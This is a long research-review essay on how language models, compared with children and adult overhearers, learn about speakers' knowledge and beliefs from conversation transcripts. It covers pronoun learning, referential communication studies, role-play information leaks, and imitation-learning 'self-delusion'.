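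A language model in pre-training is in a similar position to the networks that received only overheard speech. In a thread, "you" may mean Ana in one post and Cal in the next, and it never means the model. This should make it easier to learn that "you" refers to whoever is being addressed and isn't a name. But the researchers gave their networks the speaker, the addressee and the person the pronoun referred to for every example. On a forum, a model has to infer these, and it may have few clues if a filter has removed the usernames or a developer has split the thread into single posts.

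In *The learning of first and second pronouns in English*, Oshima-Takane, Takane and Shultz (1999) found that networks learned the pronouns without errors when they had more overheard speech, more speakers and prior knowledge that all the speakers were people. A typical training corpus has far more speakers than any family. But learning who fills each role in a conversation is only the start of learning what each person knows.

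### Sentences about what people think

Deaf children provide some evidence that access to language is important for understanding belief. Those with signing parents tend to pass false-belief tasks at about the same age as hearing children, while those whose hearing parents don't sign often pass years later. But a deaf child in a family that only speaks misses both what the parents would have said to them and what the others say to one another, so we can't tell from the delay how much each contributes.

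Training experiments can test the effects of particular kinds of talk. Much of this work concerns sentences such as "she thinks it's her book", in which one clause, called the complement clause, states an idea and the other names the person who holds it. The whole sentence can be true even if the book belongs to someone else. Learning to use such sentences may give children a way to represent false beliefs.

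In *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding*, Lohmann and Tomasello (2003) gave three-year-olds three training sessions. Some children talked with an adult about deceptive objects, which look like one thing but are actually another, without using words such as "think". Others heard sentences with complement clauses but saw no deceptive objects. Both groups improved on false-belief tests, but a group that saw the deceptive objects without discussing them did not.

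*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation* proposes training language models on corpora with and without "know" and "believe". The first group of children improved by talking about how a thing looks and what it really is, so removing mental verbs from a corpus would leave much of the useful material in place. The evidence for complement clauses is more mixed, because other researchers using similar training found gains from talk about deceptive objects but none from complement clauses about ordinary ones.

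Boeg Thomsen, Kandemirci and colleagues argue in *Do complement clauses with first- or third-person perspective support false-belief reasoning?* (2024) that several of these experiments share a flaw. All five earlier training studies they review used complement clauses in the false-belief tests, as in "What does Aunt Sally think is inside this box?" Children who have practised such sentences may do better on the test simply because they understand the question better. In one experiment, a supposedly untrained control group also heard 12 complement clauses, and in another, the children meant to practise the construction heard only two genuine examples.

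Boeg Thomsen and colleagues therefore kept complement clauses out of both the tests and the control condition. They randomly assigned 76 three-year-olds in north-west England to three groups. Over four weeks, all the children took part in eight sessions of the same activities, which involved mistakes and disagreements. The adults described these to the first group in simple sentences, to the second in sentences such as "I thought that the book was in the drawer", and to the third in similar sentences with "she" or "he" as the subject.

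Children who heard "I thought" improved significantly more on false-belief tests than those who heard simple sentences. Children who heard about other people's thoughts did not improve significantly more than the simple-sentence group, but the two groups that heard complement clauses didn't differ significantly from each other. The study is good evidence that complement clauses can help, but it does not establish that hearing "I thought" helps more than hearing "she thought".

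The result was unexpected because earlier work had suggested that sentences about other people help more. In a 2012 experiment by Gola, children improved only if they heard sentences about what "you" or a third person thinks. Boeg Thomsen and colleagues give Gola's result little weight because each condition had 12 children, who answered only three false-belief questions, and some of the first-person sentences were strange, such as "Do I think this is a golf ball?"

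There was still reason to doubt that "I think" would teach children much about belief, because parents often use it when they are quite sure of something, as in "I think you've had enough peas for now". Such a sentence doesn't contrast what someone believes with what is true, unlike "I thought the book was in the drawer", said after finding it somewhere else.

Forums have many sentences of this second kind. Ana could report the date by writing "I thought my yeast was fine, but it expired in March", which gives her old belief, the fact and the person who was wrong. OLMo 2 seems to have picked up only part of this contrast, learning that "thinks" tends to introduce something untrue without reliably connecting the false belief to the right person.

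None of this establishes that children can learn about belief by overhearing alone. In Boeg Thomsen and colleagues' study, the children took part in the activities and the talk was directed at them. Parents who often talk about mental states have children who do somewhat better on tests of theory of mind, but that link doesn't show whether the children learned from what their parents said to them or to others.

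### Where children and models differ

A child who overhears a conversation has several things that a model in pre-training lacks, and the model has far more text.

| | Child | Language model in pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of language | An estimated 30 to 110 million words by the age of ten | Hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens |
| Shared scene | Often sees the speakers and what they are talking about | Has only what they wrote |
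| Choice of what to attend to | Can listen, look elsewhere or walk away | Trains on every token that developers include |
| Chances to take part | Can join in, try out a word and see how people respond | Has none until post-training |
| Who is speaking | Hears voices and sees faces | Depends on names that developers may have removed |

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 needed at least 300 billion tokens of training text before it did better than chance on false-belief stories. That is more than a thousand times as much language as a ten-year-old has heard, and children usually begin to pass such tests between three and five. Researchers have mostly tested models trained on amounts of text closer to a child's for grammar and general knowledge, so it is still unknown how little text a model needs to track beliefs. The gap between children and OLMo 2 suggests that children get something from their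 surroundings, or bring something to them, that models gain only very slowly from text alone.

Children probably learn from overhearing partly because they can see the scene the speakers share. In the toma game, they could learn the word only because they saw what came out of the bucket. If Fitch and colleagues' result holds up, seeing the object isn't enough, and toddlers also use what the listener sees. However, these experiments were about learning words. For a comparable test in models, researchers could train one model on transcripts of conversations and another on the same transcripts with notes on who was looking at what, then ask both what each person knew.

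The evidence on attention is weaker, because no one told the children where to look. Those who turned towards the conversation at the right moments learned more, but they may have been quicker learners for other reasons. Developers choose what a model learns from when they filter its corpus, whereas the children who "spied" on the phone call were seeking something they wanted to know.

Studies of children and of neural networks have each partly tested whether taking part helps. When Akhtar and colleagues let young overhearers handle the props before hearing the verb, seven of 16 chose the right action, compared with four in a different group of children who hadn't handled them. That difference could easily be chance. Practice at speaking made a large difference to the pronoun networks trained only on speech to the child, but hardly any to those trained on overheard speech. A learner that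 has heard enough of other people's conversations may therefore need few turns of its own to learn to use "me" and "you". These results don't show whether the same is true of beliefs. An assistant takes part in conversations during post-training, but it gets instructions and rewards at the same time, so comparing it with its base model doesn't isolate the effect of taking part.

Speaker identity would be the easiest difference to test in a language model. Children rarely have to guess whether two remarks came from the same person, and every example given to the pronoun networks identified the speaker. Researchers could retrain those networks with the speaker's number missing or scrambled in some examples, to find out how much of this information the networks need to learn the correct rule. They could run a similar test on a language model by comparing threads with correct names to threads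 with shuffled names.

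## People and models as overhearers of a finished conversation

A two-year-old may miss the point of a conversation simply because they know too few words. Adults rarely have that problem, so experiments with adults show more clearly what an overhearer loses by not taking part.

### Why partners understand more

Michael Schober and Herbert Clark ran the best-known of these experiments in 1989. Pairs of people did a matching task, in which one partner described a set of pictures and the other put them in order. Overhearers listened and tried to arrange the same pictures, but couldn't speak. As Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) recount in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, the partners were right almost every time. Overhearers who listened from the start got about 80% right in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Those who started with the third round did worst,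 at 68% to 73%, even when they could pause the recording.

The partners had an advantage because they built the descriptions together. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) observed that two people will repair, expand or replace a phrase until they reach a version both accept. In one exchange that Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark quote, a director said that a figure looked like someone climbing stairs, and her partner added that it had a diamond on the right side. They used 54 words and six turns for this figure in the first round, 11 words in the third, and four in the sixth, when the director called it just "stair climber". Someone who starts listening in the sixth round must identify the figure from only those four words.

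Even an overhearer who is there from the start is at a disadvantage, because the partners stop explaining once they understand each other. In *Grounding in communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe the aim as understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", and those purposes are the partners' own. If the matcher recognises the figure as soon as he hears about the stairs, the pair moves on, and an overhearer who needed to hear about the diamond can't ask. In the bread thread, too, Ben and Ana both know what went wrong once she reports the date, and neither explains to later readers why old yeast matters.

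Latecomers also miss most of the listeners' questions. In *Two's company but six is a crowd*, Boyce, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) ran 98 online matching games with two to six players and found that listeners said little and were more likely to ask for clarification in the early rounds.

Being allowed to speak may matter even for people who rarely speak. Madureira and Schlangen cite Eshghi and Healey's study of group conversations, in which side participants understood nearly as well as addressees, while overhearers understood less. *Remembering conversation in group settings* reports that overhearers also remembered less, but its overhearers were playing computer chess during the conversation, and the distraction could account for much of the difference.

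### Two voices or one

In 1999 Jean Fox Tree found that overhearers picked out abstract figures more accurately after listening to two people discuss them than after listening to one person describe them. Catchpole (2006), in *Interaction in dialogue*, replicated the result and tested two explanations Fox Tree had suggested. One is that a dialogue offers more than one way to see a figure, as when one partner calls it a chicken and the other an ice skater. The other is that dialogue contains more discourse markers, words such as "well" and "oh" that signal how a remark relates to the one before.

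A follow-up experiment in *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* favours the first explanation. Fox Tree, Tolins and Zeamer (2018) concluded in *Overhearing Dialogues and Monologues* that the phrases partners settle on are not objectively better than a lone speaker's, which counts against another possible explanation, that pairs find better descriptions. Their conclusion fits the poor scores of Schober and Clark's latecomers, who heard mostly such phrases.

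However, overhearers respond to the listener's small reactions. In an experiment in *Overhearers Use Addressee Backchannels in Dialog Comprehension*, people recognised a word more slowly after "oh" or "really" than after "uh huh" or a pause. Dolma's length rules remove such reactions, along with many of the short replies in which a second person offers another perspective.

### Models that read the transcript

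Wang and colleagues gave a version of Schober and Clark's task to seven vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. They used unpublished transcripts from 2001, so the models could not have trained on them. Ten pairs of students had matched ten pictures of baskets over four rounds, and ten of dogs over another four. The matcher's set had three extra pictures. Every pair got every picture right in every round. A model read the transcript of a round, saw the 13 pictures in a numbered grid, and listed, in order, the ten that the director had described.

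The three strongest models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged between 46% and 77%, depending on the round and the pictures. The three open-weight models, two versions of Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral 12B, averaged between 4% and 43%. Guessing would give about 8%. The students' perfect score is a demanding standard for any overhearer, because the students doing the matching could ask questions until they were sure.

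Wang and colleagues' results are mixed on whether models improve over repeated rounds, although they conclude that the models, unlike human overhearers, do not. GPT-4o-mini improved significantly on the baskets from every starting point, though not on the dogs. No other model improved from every starting point, but GPT-4o and Gemini both improved significantly on baskets and dogs when they started with the first round, by 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points per round. Schober and Clark's human overhearers went from about 80% to about 90% accuracy in three steps, or 3.3 points per round, which is close to what GPT-4o and Gemini gained on the dogs. The models were less accurate throughout, but the size of the gap between human and model overhearers is unknown because the two experiments used different pictures and Wang and colleagues did not have people overhear their transcripts.

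Much of the models' difficulty came from keeping their place in a long conversation. When GPT-4o and the larger Qwen model received the discussion of one picture at a time, their first-round accuracy rose by 13 to 17 points in three of four comparisons. When GPT-4o received all four rounds at once, its accuracy in the later rounds fell by 14 to 26 points, even though it could consult the fuller early descriptions. Giving the models the right answers after each round made no significant difference.

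Replacing the dialogue with summaries of each description also changed little. Another model wrote the summaries from the finished dialogues, so they could already include what both partners had contributed. The result therefore does not establish that models, unlike people, get no benefit from a conversation between two speakers.

The newest of these models dates from early 2025, and nobody appears to have published the same test with later ones.

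### What two people could share and what they do share

Knowing what each person can see may make an overhearer too quick to assume that the two understand each other. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, tested models on dialogues in which one person guides another along a route. Each person has a map that the other can't see, and the maps differ. In one pair of maps, the guide's has two parked vans and the follower's has only one, so both people can accept the phrase "the parked van" while thinking of different vans.

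The dataset contains 13,077 such phrases and records how each person understood them. In 72% of cases, the two had the same landmark in mind. In the rest, they had misunderstood each other or, far more often, had not yet settled what the phrase meant. Models had to say whether the two interpretations matched. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that Li and colleagues studied most closely, depended heavily on what it received with the dialogue:

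| Given with the dialogue | Matches recognised (%) | Non-matches recognised (%) | "Yes" answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 | 68 | 52 |
| Both maps | 82 | 52 | 73 |
| A written account of how the maps differ | 81 | 53 | 72 |
| Two blank images | 22 | 91 | 18 |

With the maps, the model recognised more of the matches but missed more cases where the two people did not yet share an interpretation. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treated what the two could have in common as evidence of what they had agreed on. The written account had almost the same effect, so the cause is the maps' content rather than their visual format.

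The maps also helped the model tell the two kinds of case apart, raising the average of its two recognition rates from 63% to 67%. But it was right only 74% of the time overall, hardly better than the 72% from always answering "yes". Later turns in the dialogue improved its judgements, because people's corrections and confirmations often reveal whether they had understood.

Not every model showed this bias. A smaller Qwen model and a small Gemma model from Google also answered "yes" more often with the maps, but a third Qwen model answered "yes" less often with them, and a larger Gemma rarely answered "yes" at all. All five models have 12 billion parameters or fewer and answered without reasoning first, so the leading models may behave differently.

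People make a similar mistake. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* describes experiments by the psychologist Boaz Keysar in which participants who knew a speaker was being sarcastic were more likely to think the addressee would notice.

### Models as partners

If models did badly in these tests only because they couldn't ask questions, they should do better as partners. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had people and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 match pictures of 12 baskets over four rounds by typing to each other. GPT-5.2 played the director, the matcher or both.

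Pairs of people improved their accuracy from 80% to over 90% and used fewer words each round. Pairs of GPT-5.2 instances fell from 92% to 77%. They used about three times as many words as people in the first round and were using just as many by the last. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy began at 85% and fell by an average of 15 points per round. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in the other three combinations and did not improve.

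GPT-5.2 produced plenty of grounding acts. The prompt suggested confirming when necessary, but the model confirmed more often than the conversation needed, often repeating a whole description after placing a basket, where a person would type "got it". Without such a prompt, assistants may do too little grounding. Zeng and colleagues cite an analysis of chat logs by Omar Shaikh and others, which found that models initiate grounding far less often than people do.

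Some of the errors arose simply because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order after the first round. The researchers had also switched off its reasoning so that it would reply quickly. With reasoning on, pairs of GPT-5.2s kept their accuracy between 83% and 100% in every round, though the researchers ran each setting at most twice. Zeng and colleagues see no sign of common ground here because accuracy did not rise steadily. But a pair that starts at 92% or 100% has little room to improve, and a single basket changes the score by eight points. Their view is better supported by the fact that even these pairs remained wordy and kept repeating their descriptions.

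They also paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, again at most twice each. Accuracy in these games ranged from 8% to 92%. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with the models released since.

### Learning when to ask

Madureira and Schlangen argue that the problem starts with learning from transcripts. In their example, Alice tells Bob that magpies are building a nest outside. Bob could answer "Awesome!", but he asks, "Building what?" Madureira and Schlangen distinguish between everything a listener could ask about an utterance, which they call its clarification potential, and what a particular listener needs to ask. A transcript records one listener's reaction at each point, but not the need behind it.

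In supervised learning, a model learns to reproduce reactions to a conversation it took no part in, which is why Madureira and Schlangen call it an overhearer. They point out that people who label dialogues are usually overhearers too, as were the annotators of the phone calls in Common-ToM. Many people who judge a finished system's replies are also overhearers. The description fits pre-training well, but it doesn't fit an assistant in use, because the user is talking to it and can answer its questions.

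Madureira and Schlangen ran a small pilot to find out how well people can predict a request for clarification. They used CoDraw, a game in which one player describes a scene and the other rebuilds it from clip art. They chose 90 moments from finished games, and at half of them the original player had asked for clarification. Three annotators read the dialogue up to each moment, looked at the unfinished picture, and decided what to do next, including whether to ask.

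One annotator asked at 36% of the moments and another at 85%. The annotators' average F1 against the original players' decisions was 0.51. Average pairwise agreement among the three annotators was 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.06 when the researchers counted the original player as a fourth annotator. The annotators' average agreement with the original player was therefore about −0.06, so they were no better than chance at predicting whether that player had asked.

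The annotators' F1 score of 0.51 supports the same conclusion. Because half the moments contained a request, someone who asked at random half the time would score 0.50, and someone who always asked would score 0.67. Madureira and Schlangen remark that 0.51 is not much higher than the 0.41 that trained models had reached, but the models' test was harder, because only about 11% of the second player's messages in ordinary CoDraw games are requests for clarification. A program that always asked would score about 0.20 on that test. The models had therefore learned something about when players ask, whereas the annotators, who had no such training, showed no sign of knowing.

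Low agreement limits how well anyone can predict a single player's choice, but a model can still learn how often people ask in a given kind of situation. Suppose 40% of players would ask at moments of a certain kind. A model that gives a request a probability of 0.4 has an expected penalty of 0.97 bits, the lowest possible without further information, compared with 2.67 bits for a model that gives it a probability of 0.01. Training therefore pushes the model towards the right proportion, even though each game records only one choice, as long as similar moments recur.

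F1 can't measure this kind of success. If the first model had to answer yes or no, its best guess would always be that the player won't ask, so it would miss every request. Madureira and Schlangen propose a fairer test. Annotators would see several possible requests at each moment and mark the ones they find acceptable. Researchers could then check whether a model gives most of its probability to those requests.

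A model that passed would still be unable to detect when it needs clarification. An assistant that asked for clarification at 40% of such moments would match the human rate, but it might ask when it had understood and stay silent when it hadn't. Players ask because they have missed something, and an assistant may have missed something different. This part of the argument still holds, and GPT-5.2's constant confirmations are consistent with it.

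Madureira and Schlangen suggest training models that take part in conversations, for example with reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that this is somewhat circular, since it requires a good simulated partner. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) reports a somewhat encouraging result. Models played repeated picture-matching games with each other, and these games were used to train speakers to be understood in fewer words. When the trained speakers then described photographs to people, their messages became 41% shorter over the course of a game, while the listeners' success rose by 16%. Earlier studies had found that models do not shorten their messages in this way on their own. Practice with a simulated partner carried over to real ones, at least for describing photographs. The games did not test whether a model can learn when to ask a question.

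## What a transcript cannot show about its speakers

Even if developers kept the whole bread thread, with every name, time and short reply, it would not show Ana looking at the yeast packet. It would contain only her report, a sentence with a date in it, which a model can learn to write without looking at anything. Madureira and Schlangen point out that transcripts give only limited evidence of what the people in them understood or intended. A model can predict a conversation well without knowing this and still go wrong when it has to take its own turn.

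### Two boxes

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with an example involving two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, with the prize equally likely to be in either. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model then trains on a record of many rounds, which includes the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

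The model can learn to predict this record as well as anyone could. It has no way to tell which box the expert will open, so it gives each a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has opened box 1, the prize is certain to be there:

P(prize | expert opens box 1) = 1

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It samples from its prediction of what the expert would do, which amounts to tossing a coin, and gets box 1. Its input now contains the same words as in training, so it again gives the prize a probability of 1. But a coin toss has nothing to do with where the prize is, so the true chance is the average over the two arrangements:

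P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

The "do" marks an action that doesn't depend on the hidden fact. When the expert opens box 1, the choice is evidence about the prize because the expert's knowledge caused it. The model chooses without that knowledge, so its own choice tells it nothing about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call the error of treating that choice as evidence a self-delusion.

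Someone who posts "I checked, the yeast is dead" has usually checked, so a model is right to predict the later replies as if the yeast were dead. When a model generates the same sentence in its own answer, nobody has checked, but the sentence becomes part of its input. Because such sentences in training usually came from people who had checked, the model is likely to continue as if the yeast were dead. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that lacks information about who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. The guess then counts as evidence for Maxwell when the model predicts its next words, which makes it more likely to keep treating Maxwell as the author. More training data of the same kind would not help, because the model's predictions of that data are already correct.

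The error also occurs when the expert is only sometimes right. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Seeing the expert play a machine once raises the chance that it is the best from 0.2 to 0.6. When a model imitated the expert and treated its own choices as the same kind of evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs of 20 rounds. When it learned only from the payouts, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs.

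Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be small when the visible text largely reveals the hidden fact. For example, if Ana has already typed out the date on the packet, the model doesn't have to guess it.

A model can also learn the wrong lesson when the people in the record are unskilled. In a card game that Douglas and colleagues describe, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the games they open with a diamond, because they usually play a heart later. A model that trains on their games and imitates the winners therefore opens with a heart two times in three, even though it would play the other two diamonds correctly if it opened with one. Similarly, an assistant might avoid recommending a good method because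 most people who tried it on a forum got a later step wrong.

### What people leave unsaid

The expert in the two-box game appears in the record, but most people who read Ana's first post and have no idea what is wrong will not appear in the thread.

Suppose 100 people read a question on a forum and ten of them know the answer. If 30% of those who know reply, and 2% of the others write to say that they don't know, the question will get on average 3 replies from people who know and 1.8 from people who don't. The 10% of readers who know the answer write more than 60% of the replies. A model trained on these replies learns how people write once they have decided to reply. But an assistant has to respond every time, including when a person with the same knowledge would have stayed silent.

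No study appears to have measured how often people in threads stay silent because they don't know, or how often they write "I don't know". *Navigating the Grey Area* has related figures from Stack Exchange. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) counts phrases of certainty and uncertainty in the site's questions and answers, as they appear in a public training corpus called the Pile:

| Phrases per million words | Questions | Answers |
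|---|---|---|
| Certainty, such as "I'm sure" | 280 | 104 |
| Uncertainty, such as "it could be" | 222 | 436 |

People asking for help sound more certain than the people helping them. For example, Ana is sure about her yeast in her first post, but she is wrong. Some of the certainty may be politeness, as in "I'm sure this is simple". The counts also don't record who was right. Still, a model can't simply treat a confident tone as a sign of knowledge.

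A model's expressions of doubt may follow habits of phrasing rather than the limits of what it has learned. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports that GPT-2 used phrases like "not sure" or "perhaps" in roughly 4% of its continuations, whether or not the prompts resembled its training text. It predicted the unfamiliar text less well, so its probabilities contained some evidence of unfamiliarity, but its wording did not. The largest version of GPT-2 completed a sentence about the population of Mars with "6.6 billion people". GPT-2 is an old base model, and developers can train assistants to say when they don't know something, but the result suggests that prediction alone may not teach a model when to do so.

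People also leave out what they expect everyone to know. "People murder" is a more common phrase than "people breathe", because breathing is too obvious to mention. Researchers call this reporting bias, and Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) measured it in image captions in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. They searched for words that might express position, number, time or absence, then read samples to estimate how often they did. In LAION, a web collection with billions of captions, about 0.1% described where one thing was relative to another and 0.1% described something as absent or untrue, while 3.2% contained the word "black".

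A transcript leaves out what its speakers have no reason to mention. Cal doesn't write that he has skipped Ana's second post, just as nobody captions a photo of a dog and a cat "there are no parrots". Image models lacked skills that depend on such unstated details. More data and larger models alone did not supply those skills, but better instructions to caption writers helped. For the same photos, captions written under the instructions for two newer datasets contained two to three times as many mentions of number and position as those written under the instructions for an older one.

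Threads may have less of this bias than captions because nobody asks caption writers questions. When Ben asks, Ana gives a date that she would not have thought to mention. But what people know appears in the text mainly when someone asks or something goes wrong. To get the rest, developers would have to ask the writers what they knew, which would also provide the kind of labelled documents that Andreas recommends.

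### One writer for every part

Ana, Ben and Cal each wrote without knowing what the others were thinking. When one model writes a whole conversation, however, it can use what every character knows. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) tested how much difference this makes in *Is this the real life?* by giving GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open-weight model, 90 social scenarios in which two characters had private goals and private information.

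In one condition, a single model had both characters' information and wrote the conversation as a script. In another, two agents each played one character with only that character's information. In a third, each agent also had the other's information. GPT-4 rated how well the characters achieved their goals, and the scripts scored significantly higher than the agents with private information. Human judges also found the scripts more natural, partly because the agents were long-winded.

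In one task, two strangers at a party had to find a mutual friend, each knowing only their own list of friends. On average, the scripts first mentioned the friend's name 13% of the way through the conversation, compared with 39% for the separate agents. In one script, a stranger brings up the right friend, Jacob, almost at once, which is easy when the writer has both lists. Giving each agent the other's list raised their scores to about the scripts' level.

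In bargaining over a purchase, however, information about the other side was not enough to close the gap in scores between scripts and conversations between separate agents. Scripts ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for separate agents. The scripted characters were also more eager to agree.

Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripts, giving it only the speaking character's information for each turn. It learned to close deals, reaching 93%, but barely improved at tasks like finding a mutual friend. In one conversation, it asks whether the other stranger knows Chris and, when that fails, tries Demetrius. It had learned from the scripts to mention a name straight away, but the scriptwriter could see both characters' lists when choosing that name. The fine-tuned model could see only one, so it was in the same position as the model that copies an expert's choice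 of box.

Both models are old, but the problem lies in the training data. Artificial dialogues often have it, while real threads don't have it in this form because their participants couldn't see each other's private information. In *Mind2Dialogue*, for example, the Oracle can read the simulated user's mental state, so a student model might learn to treat its guesses about users as facts.

### Playing someone who knows less

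A model that writes Cal's post with the full thread in its input has to leave out Ana's report. People find it hard to set aside their own knowledge, a difficulty psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, looked for it in models that play characters in games. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The model plays a character who is listening but knows no Spanish, and a companion asks what the mechanics said.

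Each scene had a twin with a different object and place. Zhang counted how often replies mentioned the facts of their own scene, then subtracted how often they mentioned the twin's facts, to correct for lucky guesses. Across 11 open-weight models, the difference was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. In a second set of scenes, it was 72 points for private messages the character couldn't read, the case closest to Cal's.

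Ten of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of the scenes when Zhang asked them, out of character, whether the character could understand the speech. They still leaked the information in those scenes, by 68 points.

Leading commercial models did much better. Five of the six leaked by at most 9 points in the main tests and still used information that the character was entitled to. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked by 26 points in the foreign-language scenes with little reasoning and by 3 points with more. But some of the good results depended on how the scene's data was laid out. Changing only the layout raised the leak from 0 to 62 points in one open model, Gemma-4-31B, and a combination of such changes raised it from 0 to 21 points in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

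Zhang suggests that models learned this from fiction, where narrators often translate foreign speech for the reader and report what the characters failed to notice. When Zhang asked models to act as the scene's author and write the character's line, they leaked nearly as much. This fits the idea, but nobody has traced the behaviour to particular training texts. Giving the model only what the character could observe was the most reliable remedy, reducing the average leak from 61 points to zero. Falcon's attention mask similarly hides other branches of a thread.

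A model can also keep information the character should not have out of the character's words while letting it affect the character's judgements. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, had GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models play survey respondents who had never heard of certain real items. Each item had an invented twin with a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. When asked directly, the simulated respondents never claimed to know a real item. But they rated real items about which the facts were favourable 0.32 points higher than the twins on a seven-point scale.

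People who have never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to Psyllyer humb because it sounds more like a real thing, and Lee and colleagues had no human ratings for comparison. Familiar-sounding names explain the results for household chemicals less well. Chemicals with favourable facts scored 0.29 points above their twins, and those with unfavourable facts scored 0.57 points below. If the real names had only sounded more familiar, both groups should have differed from their twins in the same direction.

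Getting a model to imitate a less able reader has also proved difficult. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), Balog and Bakken compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on reading tests. The pupils answered about two thirds of the questions correctly. Models told to answer as a typical fifth-grader, who might make mistakes, scored between 96% and 99%. The word "typical" could explain part of the gap. If most pupils get a question right, the typical answer is the right one, so a model that always gives the typical answer will score far above the average pupil. Limiting how many facts from the text the model could use brought its results closer to the pupils'.

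Base models may have some advantage in playing people who are wrong, because they trained on what such people wrote. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), base models and assistants both struggle to "unknow" what a given person wouldn't know, but base models can reproduce false beliefs and mistaken methods typical of real people. Running Zhang's scenes on base models and on the assistants made from them would help distinguish the effects of pre-training from those of later training.

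### Learning how to find out

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can learn to act well from a record of other people's actions when the record includes people finding things out. Suppose the expert in the two-box example doesn't know where the prize is, and always lifts one lid slightly before choosing. A model that copies this expert will lift the lid too, and its choice will then depend on what it has seen, as the expert's did.

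In one experiment, a model learned by imitating an expert on systems of five variables. The expert first changed each variable to see what it affected, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. Variable D never affected variable E in the training examples, even indirectly, but it had a strong effect on E in the test systems. The model ran its own experiments, used the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward.

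The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. In their puzzle, a reward depends on an object's colour, shape or texture, and the player has to experiment to find out which. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of these properties ever mattered. Chinchilla could solve puzzles that depended on the third, but only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

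Forum threads contain many experiments of this kind. Ben asks for the date because he needs it, and another baker might tell Ana to stir some yeast into warm water and see whether it foams. A model that had learned the strategy could ask the user to look at the packet instead of writing as if it had looked. This works only if the training text includes the experiments and the model can act when someone uses it. Filters against short replies may remove some of those experiments. Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, or that hidden causes stop being a problem.

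Post-training gives a model some practice at acting. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes the false evidence and leads it towards the best strategy. In the card game, the model always wins after an opening diamond, because it plays the other two correctly. Each round of retraining on its winning games therefore raises the probability of that opening, from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, approaching 1.

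This retraining works because the data includes the results of the model's actions. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text simply goes back into a training corpus, further training will confirm its delusions. If a model says a user's yeast is dead and the user replies that it is foaming, the reply is evidence against the model's claim. A rater who sees only a fluent answer has no such evidence and may reward the answer. Training on human preferences is therefore most likely to help when raters can tell whether the model had any basis for its answers.

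### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Once an assistant has worked out what Ana believes, it still has to choose a reply that suits her. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) argues that most tests measure only the ability to predict other people, which it calls literal theory of mind, and not the ability to adapt to a partner's behaviour, which it calls functional theory of mind.

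In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always made the same move, and they also had to predict the partner's next move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Regret is the average number of points per round that a player loses by not always making the winning move. Choosing at random gives a regret of 1.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly (%) | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
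|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base model | 96.8 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat model | 92.1 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | 96.7 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B, reasoning model | 63.7 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The base Llama model predicted nearly every move but played almost at random. The chat version predicted less well but lost fewer points, and the smaller Llama 2 models showed the same pattern. Riemer and colleagues find this unsurprising because chat training shifts a model from pure prediction towards interaction. However, the differences in regret (points lost) between base and chat models are within the margins of error.

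Some of the failure has little to do with understanding the partner. When the researchers told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what the partner's next move would be, its regret was still 0.24. They suspect that such models have trouble reasoning over a long record of earlier rounds.

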